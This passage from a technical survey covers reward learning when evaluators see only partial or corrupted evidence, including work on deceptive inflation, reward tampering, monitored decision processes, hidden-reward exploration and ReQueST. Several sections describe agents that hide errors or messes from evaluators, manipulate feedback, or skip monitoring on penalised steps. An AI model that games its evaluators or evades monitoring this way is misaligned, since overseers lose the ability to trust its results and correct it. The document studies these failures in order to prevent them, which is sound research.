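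More suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a program prints nothing when it installs successfully. If evaluators distrust silence, the agent learns to produce a long log that nobody wants to read, because the log proves that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if the evaluator's observations depend on events in a fixed way, a policy that looks best to the evaluator, but isn't, must show at least one of the two when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof rests on a simple identity:

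apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than it does the best policy.

More evaluators wouldn't help, since they would all read the same log, but the learning system can do better by taking into account what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues show that if the system knows how the evaluator interprets each log, it can infer the true total reward except for a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*, meaning changes in reward that cancel out in the evaluator's averages. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that discards errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, a reward of 6 for each gives the same feedback as a reward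 of 10 with the command and 2 without it. A system that infers the second pair will learn to use the command.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction on four simulated cases in which the standard method failed. It found the best policy in three of them, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the reward.

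Real evaluators don't have beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe their beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four samples of code and sees no flaws, though one sample has a flaw. The scores therefore don't show how bad flaws are, and a reward that favours flaws fits them as well as the true reward does. Adding one sample with a flaw that the evaluator notices fixes this. If that sample scores −4, for example, and similar code with no visible flaw scores 1, then a flaw is worth −5, and the system can apply this value to the flaw that the evaluator missed. But the system needs to know what the evaluator noticed, and to recognise flaws that the evaluator can't.

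Evaluators of language-model agents mostly see the final result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a second model to search the whole record of the agent's work for deception, and a verifier that penalises the agent for any deception it can confirm.

### Evidence that fits two explanations

An agent can also be wrong about what it observes directly, like the robot in the bathroom that may have misread the person's signal. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it read the signal correctly. Both explanations predict the same observations, so after a thousand observations the odds are still 9 to 1, and the robot's conclusion comes entirely from the beliefs its designers gave it. It could settle the question if it saw the person choose between the two rooms from the hall, where its perception works, because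 there the two explanations predict different choices.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* why agents generally depend on their designers in this way. To infer the true reward from what people do or say, an agent needs a rule that gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible reward. It can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to specify it. They might assume that people act more or less rationally, but that rule does not describe data the agent has tampered with. If the rule is wrong, the agent may also treat a valid correction as uninformative and ignore it.

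The same paper describes an agent that needs no such rule. It predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that reward. It can learn to predict this from experience, provided that people's feedback works the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent therefore gains nothing by manipulating the people who evaluate it. However, it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy. It also adopts any mistakes people would have made under that policy, so it does not protect against a supervisor who is sincerely wrong.

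### Rooms the robot has to enter

The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues note that this rules out traps. The random walk in their proof takes the robot into every room, including the cellar. If the robot can fall down the cellar stairs and never get back up, the diameter of the house is infinite, and so is the bound on the time the robot needs to collect its reports.

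Even without traps, the guarantee of low regret does little to limit harm during learning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single step can lose at most 1 in reward, and the guarantee concerns the average over an unlimited time. A robot that floods the kitchen a hundred times while collecting reports therefore has the same long-run average regret as an otherwise identical robot that never floods it.

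Evaluations in a safe state avoid much of this problem. While in the laboratory, the robot can ask about ending up at the bottom of the cellar stairs and learn that this is bad without going there. But it also has to learn where its actions lead, and it can't learn from an evaluation of the cellar which step will make it fall. The comparison policy in the proof of low regret learns this by trying the steps.

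Cross-checking among risky states gives no such protection, because the robot has to be in a room to receive its reports. The reports from any q rooms could all be false, so the robot can't be certain of any reward until it has been in at least q + 1 rooms. With q = 3, it has to enter four risky rooms before it can be sure about any room. If the cellar is one of those four, the robot will have entered it before it can be sure of the danger.

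The robot could also read stories in the laboratory. It would not need to travel, and its sensors would be reliable there, so the only errors left would be those of the storytellers. A vote can't remove these errors if all the storytellers share them.

### More states than anyone can evaluate

A house with ten rooms has few states, but a robot that can tell apart every arrangement of the furniture has far too many to visit or ask about. The bound on the time needed to collect reports grows with the cube of the number of states, so it is too large to be useful when there are very many states, and it is infinite when their number is infinite. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues left open what condition the observation graph must meet if the agent has to generalise from some states to others. In practice, designers train a model on the states that people have evaluated and use it to predict the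 rewards of the rest.

A model with a low average error can still lead to high regret. Suppose the model is exactly right about 9,999 of 10,000 states but gives the other a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. The model's average error is 0.0001. If the best state has a true reward of 0.9, an agent that can reach and stay in any state will choose the overrated one and lose 0.9 per step.

A guarantee on regret needs a limit on the largest error. If the model is wrong by at most δ in every state, the state it rates highest is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because the model may overrate the first by δ and underrate the second by δ. If we know only the average error over 10,000 states, the error in a single state could be 10,000 times the average. The errors in the highest-rated and best states together can't exceed that amount either, so to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 per step,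 the average error must be at most 0.00001. This requirement gets stricter as the number of states grows, and with infinitely many states and no further assumptions, no average error above zero is low enough.

The same thing can happen with chatbots. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, training can still push the chatbot towards the answers whose rewards the model overestimates most. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a simpler method, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The paper's bound on regret grows with the reward model's largest error.

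*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious component. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers equally often. People would accept the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, but the second sounds more confident, so its spurious component is 1 and the first's is 0. If true acceptability has 70% of the weight, the first answer gets a reward of 0.42 and the second gets 0.58. Training then makes the second answer more common, and the acceptance rate falls from 50% towards 40%. In the paper's own example of this problem, the reward looked predictive during training.

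Generalisation works better if the reward depends on a few known features. Lang and Forré imagine writing stories for a child called Alice, who cares only about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories, each with a different mixture of these features, at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving the resulting four equations in four unknowns shows that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. The four ratings are therefore enough to predict her rating of any story. If the only scary story were missing, we could not work out the value of scariness from the other three ratings, unless we already knew how it was related to the other values.

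The evidence therefore has to cover features instead of states. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that if human feedback covers the relevant features and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so four times as much feedback halves it. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may miss risks from more complex preferences. Somebody also has to choose the features, and may leave out one that matters. If Alice hates stories in which animals die, and no animal dies in any of the four she rated, her ratings will fit the four features perfectly, but the next story may still upset her.

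When cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues fall back on quantilisation, which picks at random among options with high observed reward. The method works regardless of the source of the error, so it can also help against mistaken evaluations. Its bound on regret is about 0.06 per step when 0.1% of states are corrupt, but the bound becomes weak if a shared bias affects a large proportion of the states. They also leave open how an agent should pick at random from infinitely many states.

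## Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes or never

In the examples so far, the robot received a number for the room it was in, and the question was whether the number was true. A real household robot often receives no number, because the owner is out or the room has no sensor. If it spills water while nobody is watching, the spill is just as bad, but the robot gets no penalty, and it never will if the floor dries before the owner comes home. The robot still has to work out that spilling water is bad, and that hiding the puddle or breaking a sensor doesn't make the spill any less bad.

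### A decision process with a monitor

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such tasks as two coupled parts. The *environment* is an ordinary decision process with true rewards. The *monitor* is a process that determines whether the agent sees each of those rewards. It has its own states, such as the owner being home or away, and can have its own actions, such as calling the owner. The monitor also gives its own reward, usually a penalty for being watched, and the agent always sees this reward.

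At every step the agent picks an environment action and a monitor action together. It then receives

observed reward = M(true reward, monitor state, monitor action),

where the output of the monitor function M is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". The agent's task is to maximise the sum of true rewards and monitor rewards, with later ones counting slightly less, and the true rewards count whether or not it sees them.

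The robot's behaviour can affect the monitor, for example when the robot walks out of a camera's range, but the monitor never affects the true reward. So a robot that learns that spilling is bad when the owner is home can conclude that it is also bad when the owner is away.

Schulze and Evans (2018) and Krueger and colleagues (2020) had already studied a simpler problem, called active reinforcement learning, in which the agent decides at each step whether to accept a fixed penalty to see its reward. In a monitored decision process, a request to see the reward can fail, the penalty can vary, and the agent may have to take several actions before it can see any reward, such as walking to another room and switching on a camera.

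### What to do with a blank

Suppose a robot can make round trips from the hall to either the cellar or the kitchen. The cellar trip gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other, for a total of −8. The kitchen trip is better, since its rewards of −1 and 1 total 0. On every move, the robot can choose whether to be watched, without penalty. If it counts the missing reward on an unwatched move as 0, it will go unwatched on the move that gives −10, ask to be watched on the move that gives 2, and conclude that each cellar trip is worth 2.

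Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling unseen rewards in three grids of nine squares. The goal square gives a reward of 1, penalty squares give −10, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2. In two of the grids, the agent asks to be monitored. In the third, it has to press a button in one of the squares to switch monitoring on or off. The best policy is to reach the goal safely without monitoring, which in the third grid means switching it off if it starts on. All five agents use versions of Q-learning, and each ended with the same policy in all 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

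| How the agent handles a blank | Goal only | Goal and penalties | Penalties and a button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns nothing from that step | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Values true rewards and monitoring costs separately, then picks the action with the highest sum | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Values them separately, but picks the environment action first | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
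| Fills it in with the average reward it has seen for that action in that square | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The agent that counts blanks as 0 walks over the penalty squares without monitoring. It asks for monitoring when it reaches the goal, although monitoring lowers its reward, because otherwise the goal would seem worthless. The agent that skips blanks asks for monitoring everywhere, since it never finds out that it could get the same reward without monitoring. The agents with two sets of values fail in the button grid for different reasons. One picks the action with the highest sum of the two values. In one corner, the true rewards favour the long safe path, while the negative reward for monitoring favours walking through the penalties to end the episode sooner, and the action with the highest sum is walking into the wall. The other agent picks the environment action first and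 never makes the detour to switch monitoring off.

Filling in the average works because the agent stores it by environment state and action only, so a penalty that it saw while watched still applies when nobody is watching. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and three conditions hold:

- the agent can get from any joint state (an environment state paired with a monitor state) to any other;
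- for every action in every environment state, there is some monitor state and action that lets the agent see the reward;
- the monitor gives either the true reward or a blank.

An agent that keeps exploring will then see every reward infinitely often, so its averages approach the true rewards and the usual proof that Q-learning converges applies. In the grid tests, this agent learned more slowly than one that always saw its rewards, taking up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy. The conditions are sufficient, but Parisi and colleagues don't claim they are necessary.

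These conditions resemble the requirement that every state have a usable observing set, in the case where no state is corrupt and one observing state is enough. The robot can use the reward it sees in the shower with the owner home to learn the reward there with the owner away. But it has to be in the shower to see that reward, so it can't get this evidence from another room. The third condition also rules out the short-circuited sensor, so the theorem handles missing rewards by assuming that the rewards the robot does see are true. If up to q joint states could give false rewards, the robot would need 2q + 1 different ways of being watched in the shower, and water could make several of them fail at once.

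### Why an optimistic agent never presses the button

The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, but many standard exploration methods stop too early when rewards are hidden. Most of them, including UCRL2, rely on optimism. The agent assumes that anything untried is very good, tries it, and either confirms this or lowers its estimate and looks elsewhere.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the problem with an agent in a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one step from the small coin. Pressing a button carries a penalty but makes the coins' rewards visible. If the agent collects a coin without pressing the button, it still receives the reward but sees only ⊥ in place of its value. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button.

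Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, the large one is eight steps away, and pressing the button costs 1. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. The agent starts by assuming that each coin is worth 10, and it compares three plans:

1. Taking the left coin without pressing the button seems to be worth 10 × 0.99, or 9.9.
2. Taking the right coin without pressing the button seems to be worth 10 × 0.99⁸, or about 9.2.
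3. Pressing the button and taking the right coin seems to be worth about 8.2.

The agent takes the left coin and sees a blank instead of the reward. Its estimate for that coin stays at 10, so the values of the three plans don't change and it takes the left coin again. It will do this forever, earning about 0.1 each time when it could have earned 0.92. If the rewards had been visible, it would have lowered its estimate to 0.1 on the first visit and gone right on the next.

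Giving the agent more visible rewards does not necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every empty square has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The agent still goes left, because taking the small coin ends the penalties sooner. Filling in missing rewards with an average of the rewards seen so far does not help either, because there is no average until the agent presses the button.

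Pressing the button isn't the best action in any world that the agent considers possible, because an agent that knew what the coins were worth would have no reason to press it. Pressing it is useful only for the information it gives, and an agent that ranks plans by the rewards they bring gives that information no weight. Another popular way to explore is to pick a possible world at random and act as if it were the real one. That doesn't help here, because the best plan in every world the agent could pick leaves the button alone.

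### Exploring without relying on reward

Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from reward. At each step, their agent

1. finds the combination of joint state and action that it has tried least, say N times;
2. computes log t / N, where t is the number of steps so far;
3. heads for that combination if the result is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

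In the corridor, the agent soon finds that it has rarely or never collected a coin with monitoring on. It presses the button, collects both coins and sees what they are worth. To learn how to reach each combination of position and action, it learns a separate set of values for that combination, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this artificial reward, because it depends only on where the agent is and what it just did.

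The agent explores less and less, because the number of tries it requires grows only with the logarithm of time. Parisi and colleagues prove that the expected proportion of steps it spends exploring is less than

(number of combinations) × D × (log t / threshold + 1) / t,

where D is the longest average time it needs to reach any combination. With 24 combinations, a D of 20 and their threshold of 0.01, the bound is about 66% after a million steps and 0.1% after a billion.

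They tested the method in eight small environments with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hides non-zero rewards half of the time. The others require the agent to take a penalty for each look, press a button, find out which of four experts is available, or perform a sequence of penalized actions in the right order. In most environments, a small coin worth 0.1 distracts the agent from a large one worth 1. They compared directed exploration with five other methods, including pure optimism, bonuses for rarely tried actions, and random actions that become rarer over time. Over 100 runs of each combination of environment and monitor, only directed exploration found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. The other methods learned fairly quickly when all rewards were visible and much worse when the agent had to take a penalty to see them.

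Visit counts explain the difference. One environment has six states in a row and a current that pushes the agent back to the left. With a button monitor in this environment, the directed agent tried every combination between 374 and 3,425 times in 40,000 steps, while some of the other agents never tried certain combinations with monitoring on. This was also the only environment where the directed agent's advantage was not significant, because the unpredictable current makes learning hard for every agent.

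Parisi and colleagues paused learning at regular intervals and scored the policy that the agent would follow if it stopped exploring, so the scores leave out the reward lost by exploring. That loss can be large. After 40,000 steps log t is about 10.6, so with a threshold of 0.01 the agent keeps exploring until it has tried everything about 1,060 times, and in this run it had not reached that point. The method tries everything as evenly as it can, including the squares in one environment that carry a penalty of 10 per visit. That is acceptable in a simulated grid but not for a robot that could fall down stairs.

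### Rewards that stay hidden

Exploration can't help if the agent can never see a reward. Parisi and colleagues worked out what an agent can still learn in that case when they defined monitored decision processes. They call two problems *indistinguishable* if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both, as in the mirror-image theorem. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is best in every problem indistinguishable from it.

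A permanently hidden reward does no harm if the robot collects it regardless of its actions, such as the reward for a hall where the robot starts and can't return. But usually the robot can choose whether to collect the hidden reward. If it can't learn whether watering the plants in the spare room is worth 1 or −1, no policy is best in both cases, so the problem is unsolvable.

In the extreme case the monitor returns ⊥ everywhere. Parisi and colleagues call this problem *hopeless*, because the agent can learn nothing about the true rewards and can only keep its monitoring costs down. Most unsolvable problems are less extreme. If one square of a grid is permanently hidden and the agent can see a reward of 1 in another, going to the visible reward is clearly better than wandering among squares worth 0. For these cases they propose a *minimax* criterion, under which the agent chooses the policy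 that does best in the worst of the indistinguishable problems:

best policy = the π that maximises, over all policies, the minimum over indistinguishable problems m′ of the expected total reward of π in m′.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, built the first algorithm for this criterion. Lowering a reward can't increase any policy's total, so every policy does worst when every hidden reward has its lowest possible value. The agent therefore only needs to solve that case. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it never sees which is on the left. The minimax agent assumes the left leads to a snake, so it goes up even if the treasure is there.

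Whether this much caution is sensible depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose one room is worth 0.1 and a hidden room could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The minimax agent stays in the known room and may lose 0.9 per step compared with an agent that knows the hidden reward. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret would spend 90% of its time in the hidden room and lose at most 0.09 per step. If the hidden room could be worth as little as −10, the regret-minimising agent would spend more than 90% of its time in the known room, so the two criteria nearly agree when the possible harm is large. Someone also has to tell the minimax agent the lowest possible reward, since it can't learn this from hidden rewards.

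A cautious agent has trouble exploring. If it assumes the worst about every reward it has not seen, it avoids the very places where it might see new ones, but if it is optimistic, it keeps looking forever for rewards that it can't see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In an *optimise* episode, the agent assumes the lowest value for rewards that it has never seen and adds a bonus to the averages of those that it has, which shrinks as it sees them more often. In an *observe* episode, it looks for rewards that it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it estimates that the chance of seeing it is at most

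1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up. In their experiments, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total.

They also give the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored decision process. With high probability, the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the minimax policy on at most about

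|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the factor that makes later rewards count less, and ρ is the smallest chance, apart from zero, of seeing a reward on a given try. If the agent sees a reward only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as when it always sees it, and Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too large to predict actual learning times. With their γ of 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone makes it ten billion times larger. In practice, they tuned the algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

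Kazemipour and colleagues' main test is a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several squares worth −10 whose rewards the agent never sees. A button switches monitoring on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, their algorithm learned the minimax policy even when monitoring revealed a reward only 5% of the time. The earlier directed agent kept walking into the squares with hidden penalties, because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw anything to correct them. With pessimistic initial guesses, it also eventually reaches the minimax policy. When Kazemipour and colleagues told their agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. Across 48 other combinations of environment and monitor, their algorithm did better than the directed agent in 43 and about as well in five.

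Caution works well in Bottleneck because its hidden squares really are as bad as possible. The tests show that the algorithm finds the minimax policy, but they don't show that this policy is right where hidden states are mostly harmless. If a minimax robot had been scored only in the kitchen of its owner's house, it would treat every other room as being as bad as the snake.

### Guessing hidden rewards from similar states

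People know that spilling water is bad without getting feedback in every room. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) gave an agent a similar ability by training a neural network to predict rewards from those the agent has seen. They released a first version in May 2025 and presented a revised one in August 2026.

Their agent waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for a table of averages. In the first experiment, the agent could give up 0.2 per step to see its reward. Over ten runs, the agent with the network came close to the best possible score and soon stopped choosing to see its reward. An agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 always chose to see its reward,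 and one that ignored unseen rewards did so whenever it watered a plant. The errors from the nine-square grid therefore also occurred with neural networks.

In the second experiment, the agent saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because the agent has no evidence that plants on the right need water. It still learned to water them, and earned almost as much on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the network generalises by dividing its average squared error on hidden rewards by that on visible ones. Here the ratio was 1.004, so the network predicted both about equally well. The definition of an unsolvable problem treats every assignment of hidden rewards as possible, but the network in effect treats things that look alike as worth the same, which was correct in this room.

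Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the right half of the room, where watering one gives a reward of −1 that the agent never sees. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different, and the ratio rose to over two billion. The ratio is this large mostly because the network fitted the rewards it had seen so closely. Predicting 1 for a cactus worth −1 gives a squared error of 4, so if the predictions stay within the range of real rewards, the error on visible rewards must have been about two billionths or less. An agent can therefore predict visible rewards almost perfectly and still be wrong about a hidden one.

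Their remedy replaces the single network with 500, each trained on the same visible rewards from a different random starting point. To improve its policy, the agent repeatedly draws ten of these networks, picks those that rate the policy lowest, and adjusts the policy to raise their average rating. A moderate version uses the lowest five of the ten, and a strict version uses only the lowest one. When the networks give similar ratings, as they do for ordinary plants, even the lowest is close to the others and the agent acts normally. When the ratings differ widely, the agent is guided by the low ones and acts more cautiously.

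They tested this in a garden where the agent saw the rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, and met five unfamiliar kinds of plant on the right. A single network led the agent to water one unfamiliar kind about 4.0 times per episode, almost as often as the ordinary plants on the right (4.1 times), though the figure varied widely between the 30 runs. The network may have rated this kind so highly because its code in the agent's input was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The moderate and strict policies watered this kind about a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. Two of the unfamiliar kinds were never watered under any policy.

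Unlike the minimax agent, this one does not have to avoid everything it has never seen rewarded. But it is cautious only where its networks disagree, and all 500 learn from the same visible rewards. If these rewards lead every network to the same mistake, the agent will make it without caution. In the garden, the visible rewards showed that watering some plants is bad, so the networks could disagree about new ones. Even so, the strict policy watered the cactus's opposite about 0.8 times per episode.

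## Experiments with a supervisor who labels only some situations

The watering agent saw its rewards in only half of the room and had to guess the rest. An agent faces a similar problem when its supervisor has time to judge only some of its work. Paul Christiano discussed this problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in a 2016 essay of that name before he and his co-authors took it up in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

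### Learning from episodes that nobody scored

The supervisor can randomly pick which episodes to score, or the agent can ask about the ones that would teach it most. Christiano and his co-authors find it more interesting to let the agent ask, because that can take less of the supervisor's time.

The simplest agent ignores every episode without a score. If a supervisor scores one cleaning session in a hundred, this agent needs a hundred times as many sessions to see the same number of rewards. Christiano and his co-authors suggest several uses for the other 99:

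- The agent can train a model to predict the reward from the state, and use its predictions with less weight than real scores.
- It can learn to spot striking events and ask for the reward of those.
- It can improve its estimates of how good each state is, because every session shows which states follow which.
- It can improve its model of how the environment responds to its actions.

Predicted rewards can be wrong, but the agent doesn't need rewards to learn what its actions do. For example, it can learn that knocking over a bucket wets the floor even from a session that nobody scored.

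They also expect this kind of training to encourage honesty. A cleaning robot could learn that asking the user "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection. If it hides a mess under the rug, the user's answer no longer predicts the inspection result, so the robot loses an easy source of information. This holds only if the inspector looks under the rug. Otherwise, hiding the mess scores as well as cleaning it up, as hiding did for the agent that discarded its error messages.

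*TraPO* (2025) is a recent version for language models that learn to reason. On problems with a known answer, the model is rewarded for getting the answer right. On the others, the reward depends on self-consistency, which roughly means that an answer scores well if the model gives it often. Training with known answers for only 10% of the problems came close to training with all of them. The known answers matter because self-consistency also rewards a model for repeating the same mistake.

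### A robot that learns from its own successes

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, built the first practical algorithm of this kind for agents controlled by neural networks. They divide the agent's world into labelled settings, where it can see its reward, and unlabelled settings, where it can't. A self-driving car, for example, might see its reward on closed courses but not on city streets. The agent can practise without limit in both. Finn and colleagues assume that both kinds of setting come from the same distribution and share one reward function.

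A model that predicts rewards learns only from labelled settings, so its predictions may be poor elsewhere. Finn and colleagues therefore adapted inverse reinforcement learning, with the agent's own successful runs in place of a human expert's:

1. The agent learns the task in the labelled settings, with an incentive to vary its actions when several are about equally good.
2. It records a set of runs there, which serve as demonstrations.
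3. It attempts the task in the unlabelled settings.
4. The algorithm adjusts a reward model so that the demonstrations score highly compared with the new attempts.
5. The agent trains on this reward model, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

Step 4 assumes that the probability of a run τ is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the run's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. If there were only two possible runs and the demonstrations contained one of them 73% of the time, that run would be worth one point more. Real robots have far too many possible runs to add up, so the algorithm estimates Z from a sample that includes the latest attempts.

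Finn and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, a small robot goes around an obstacle that it can't perceive. The obstacle has a height of 0.2 in the labelled setting and 0.5 in the unlabelled one. In another, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and the arm's mass can be up to 100 times greater in the unlabelled settings than in any labelled one. In a third, a cheetah-like robot jumps over a wall at a tenth of normal gravity. The wall is 0.2 metres high in the labelled setting and 0.5 metres high in the unlabelled one. The table shows success rates over a range of labelled and unlabelled settings.

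| Task | Trained in labelled settings only | Predicted rewards | Rewards inferred from its own successes | True rewards everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping robot | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, the arm had to find its target in a camera image. It succeeded 92% of the time with inferred rewards, 69% when trained only in labelled settings, and 100% with true rewards.

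Surprisingly, inferred rewards beat true ones in two tasks. Finn and colleagues explain that the true reward is not always the easiest to learn from when trials are few. In the obstacle task, the agent with true rewards also had only 250 trials, while the agent with inferred rewards had 550. Part of the gain therefore comes from a reward that is easier to learn from, and that part is weak evidence of how well the method recovers a supervisor's missing judgements.

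The unlabelled settings were also harder versions of the same task, with the same definition of success. If a person stood in the robot's path for the first time in an unlabelled setting, neither the labels nor the demonstrations would contain evidence about how bad it is to hit someone. A cautious agent can assume the worst about such cases. The method in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a lower bound on the reward from labelled and unlabelled data together, and uses it wherever a label is missing. In a simulation, this helped most when the labelled data came almost entirely from the best policy and so covered few other actions.

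### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Finn's robots still had to try things in the unlabelled settings, which does no damage in a simulator. To learn about a dangerous setting without entering it, an agent can show its supervisor behaviour that it has only imagined. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). A house robot could use it to ask about showering from a safe state, such as being in the laboratory, by showing its supervisor an imagined video of itself in the shower.

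The method has three stages. First, the agent acts at random in the real environment, without rewards, and records what happens. A neural network called the *environment model* learns from these recordings which situations the agent can start in and what each action leads to. Second, a search program uses the environment model to compose imagined behaviours, the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. Third, the agent acts in the real environment. At each step it simulates possible sequences of actions in the environment model, scores them with the reward model and takes the first action of the best sequence.

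The reward model predicts the probability of each label, and the reward is the average of the labels' fixed values, weighted by these probabilities. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A step with a 20% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores 0.2 − 1, or −0.8, and the agent avoids it.

The best question to ask would be the one whose answer improves the agent most, but nobody can compute this for realistic tasks. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler goals and search for one behaviour for each of them in every round:

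- **Uncertainty.** The reward model consists of four networks with different random starting points. The search looks for behaviour on which they disagree, because a label there is likely to change the model.
- **High predicted reward.** If the user labels this behaviour as neutral or unsafe, they have found an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
- **Low predicted reward.** Ordinary behaviour contains few dangerous moments, so these questions add examples of danger. They also let the user check that the model has the right idea of what is unsafe.
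- **Novelty.** The search looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. This helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is not yet a reliable guide.

A search with no other constraint might propose behaviour that is impossible or that the user can't make sense of. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a term for realism, and choose the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

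Here J measures how well the behaviour meets the goal, p is its probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ = 0.1, a behaviour that is a million times less likely than another must score about 1.4 points higher on J to be chosen. At the strictest setting, the search picks only the actions, and the environment model determines what follows.

### Results with simulated users

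Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, moving around a flat square and playing a car racing game. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the user, so the labels were always right. They compared ReQueST with two baselines in which the user labelled real behaviour from the training environment. One baseline followed the current reward model, and the other acted at random.

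The square contains a goal and a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, from which it rarely reaches the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. The baselines' models recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time by getting caught in the trap.

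The baselines failed because the user labelled only states that the agent had visited. States near the start were neutral and the goal was further up and to the right, so the reward models predicted high reward even further in that direction. ReQueST's model made the same mistake at first. The first states it predicted to have high reward and asked the user about were in the upper right corner, and the user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, its high-reward questions were mostly about states in the goal, its low-reward questions were about states in the trap, and its questions about uncertain states were mostly around the edges of the two regions.

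In the racing game, ReQueST also earned more reward than both baselines. When Reddy and colleagues removed the four goals one at a time, removing the low-reward questions hurt performance most in this game, because cars seldom leave the road unless someone steers them off it. In the digit and navigation tasks, uncertainty was the most useful goal.

ReQueST has no such advantage when the agent faces the same situations in testing as in training, because questions about real behaviour already cover those states. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation agents in their training environments, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse.

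### Gaps in the imagined world

With ReQueST, the user can label places the agent has never visited, but the environment model still learns from recordings of places the agent has visited. The navigation result does not test this limit, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion into the model by hand. They also set λ to 0 and made each question a single step that could end anywhere on the map, so the user could label any point. In the task itself, the agent moves at most 0.01 per step and needs more than 140 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. The perfect score shows how useful complete coverage is once an agent has it.

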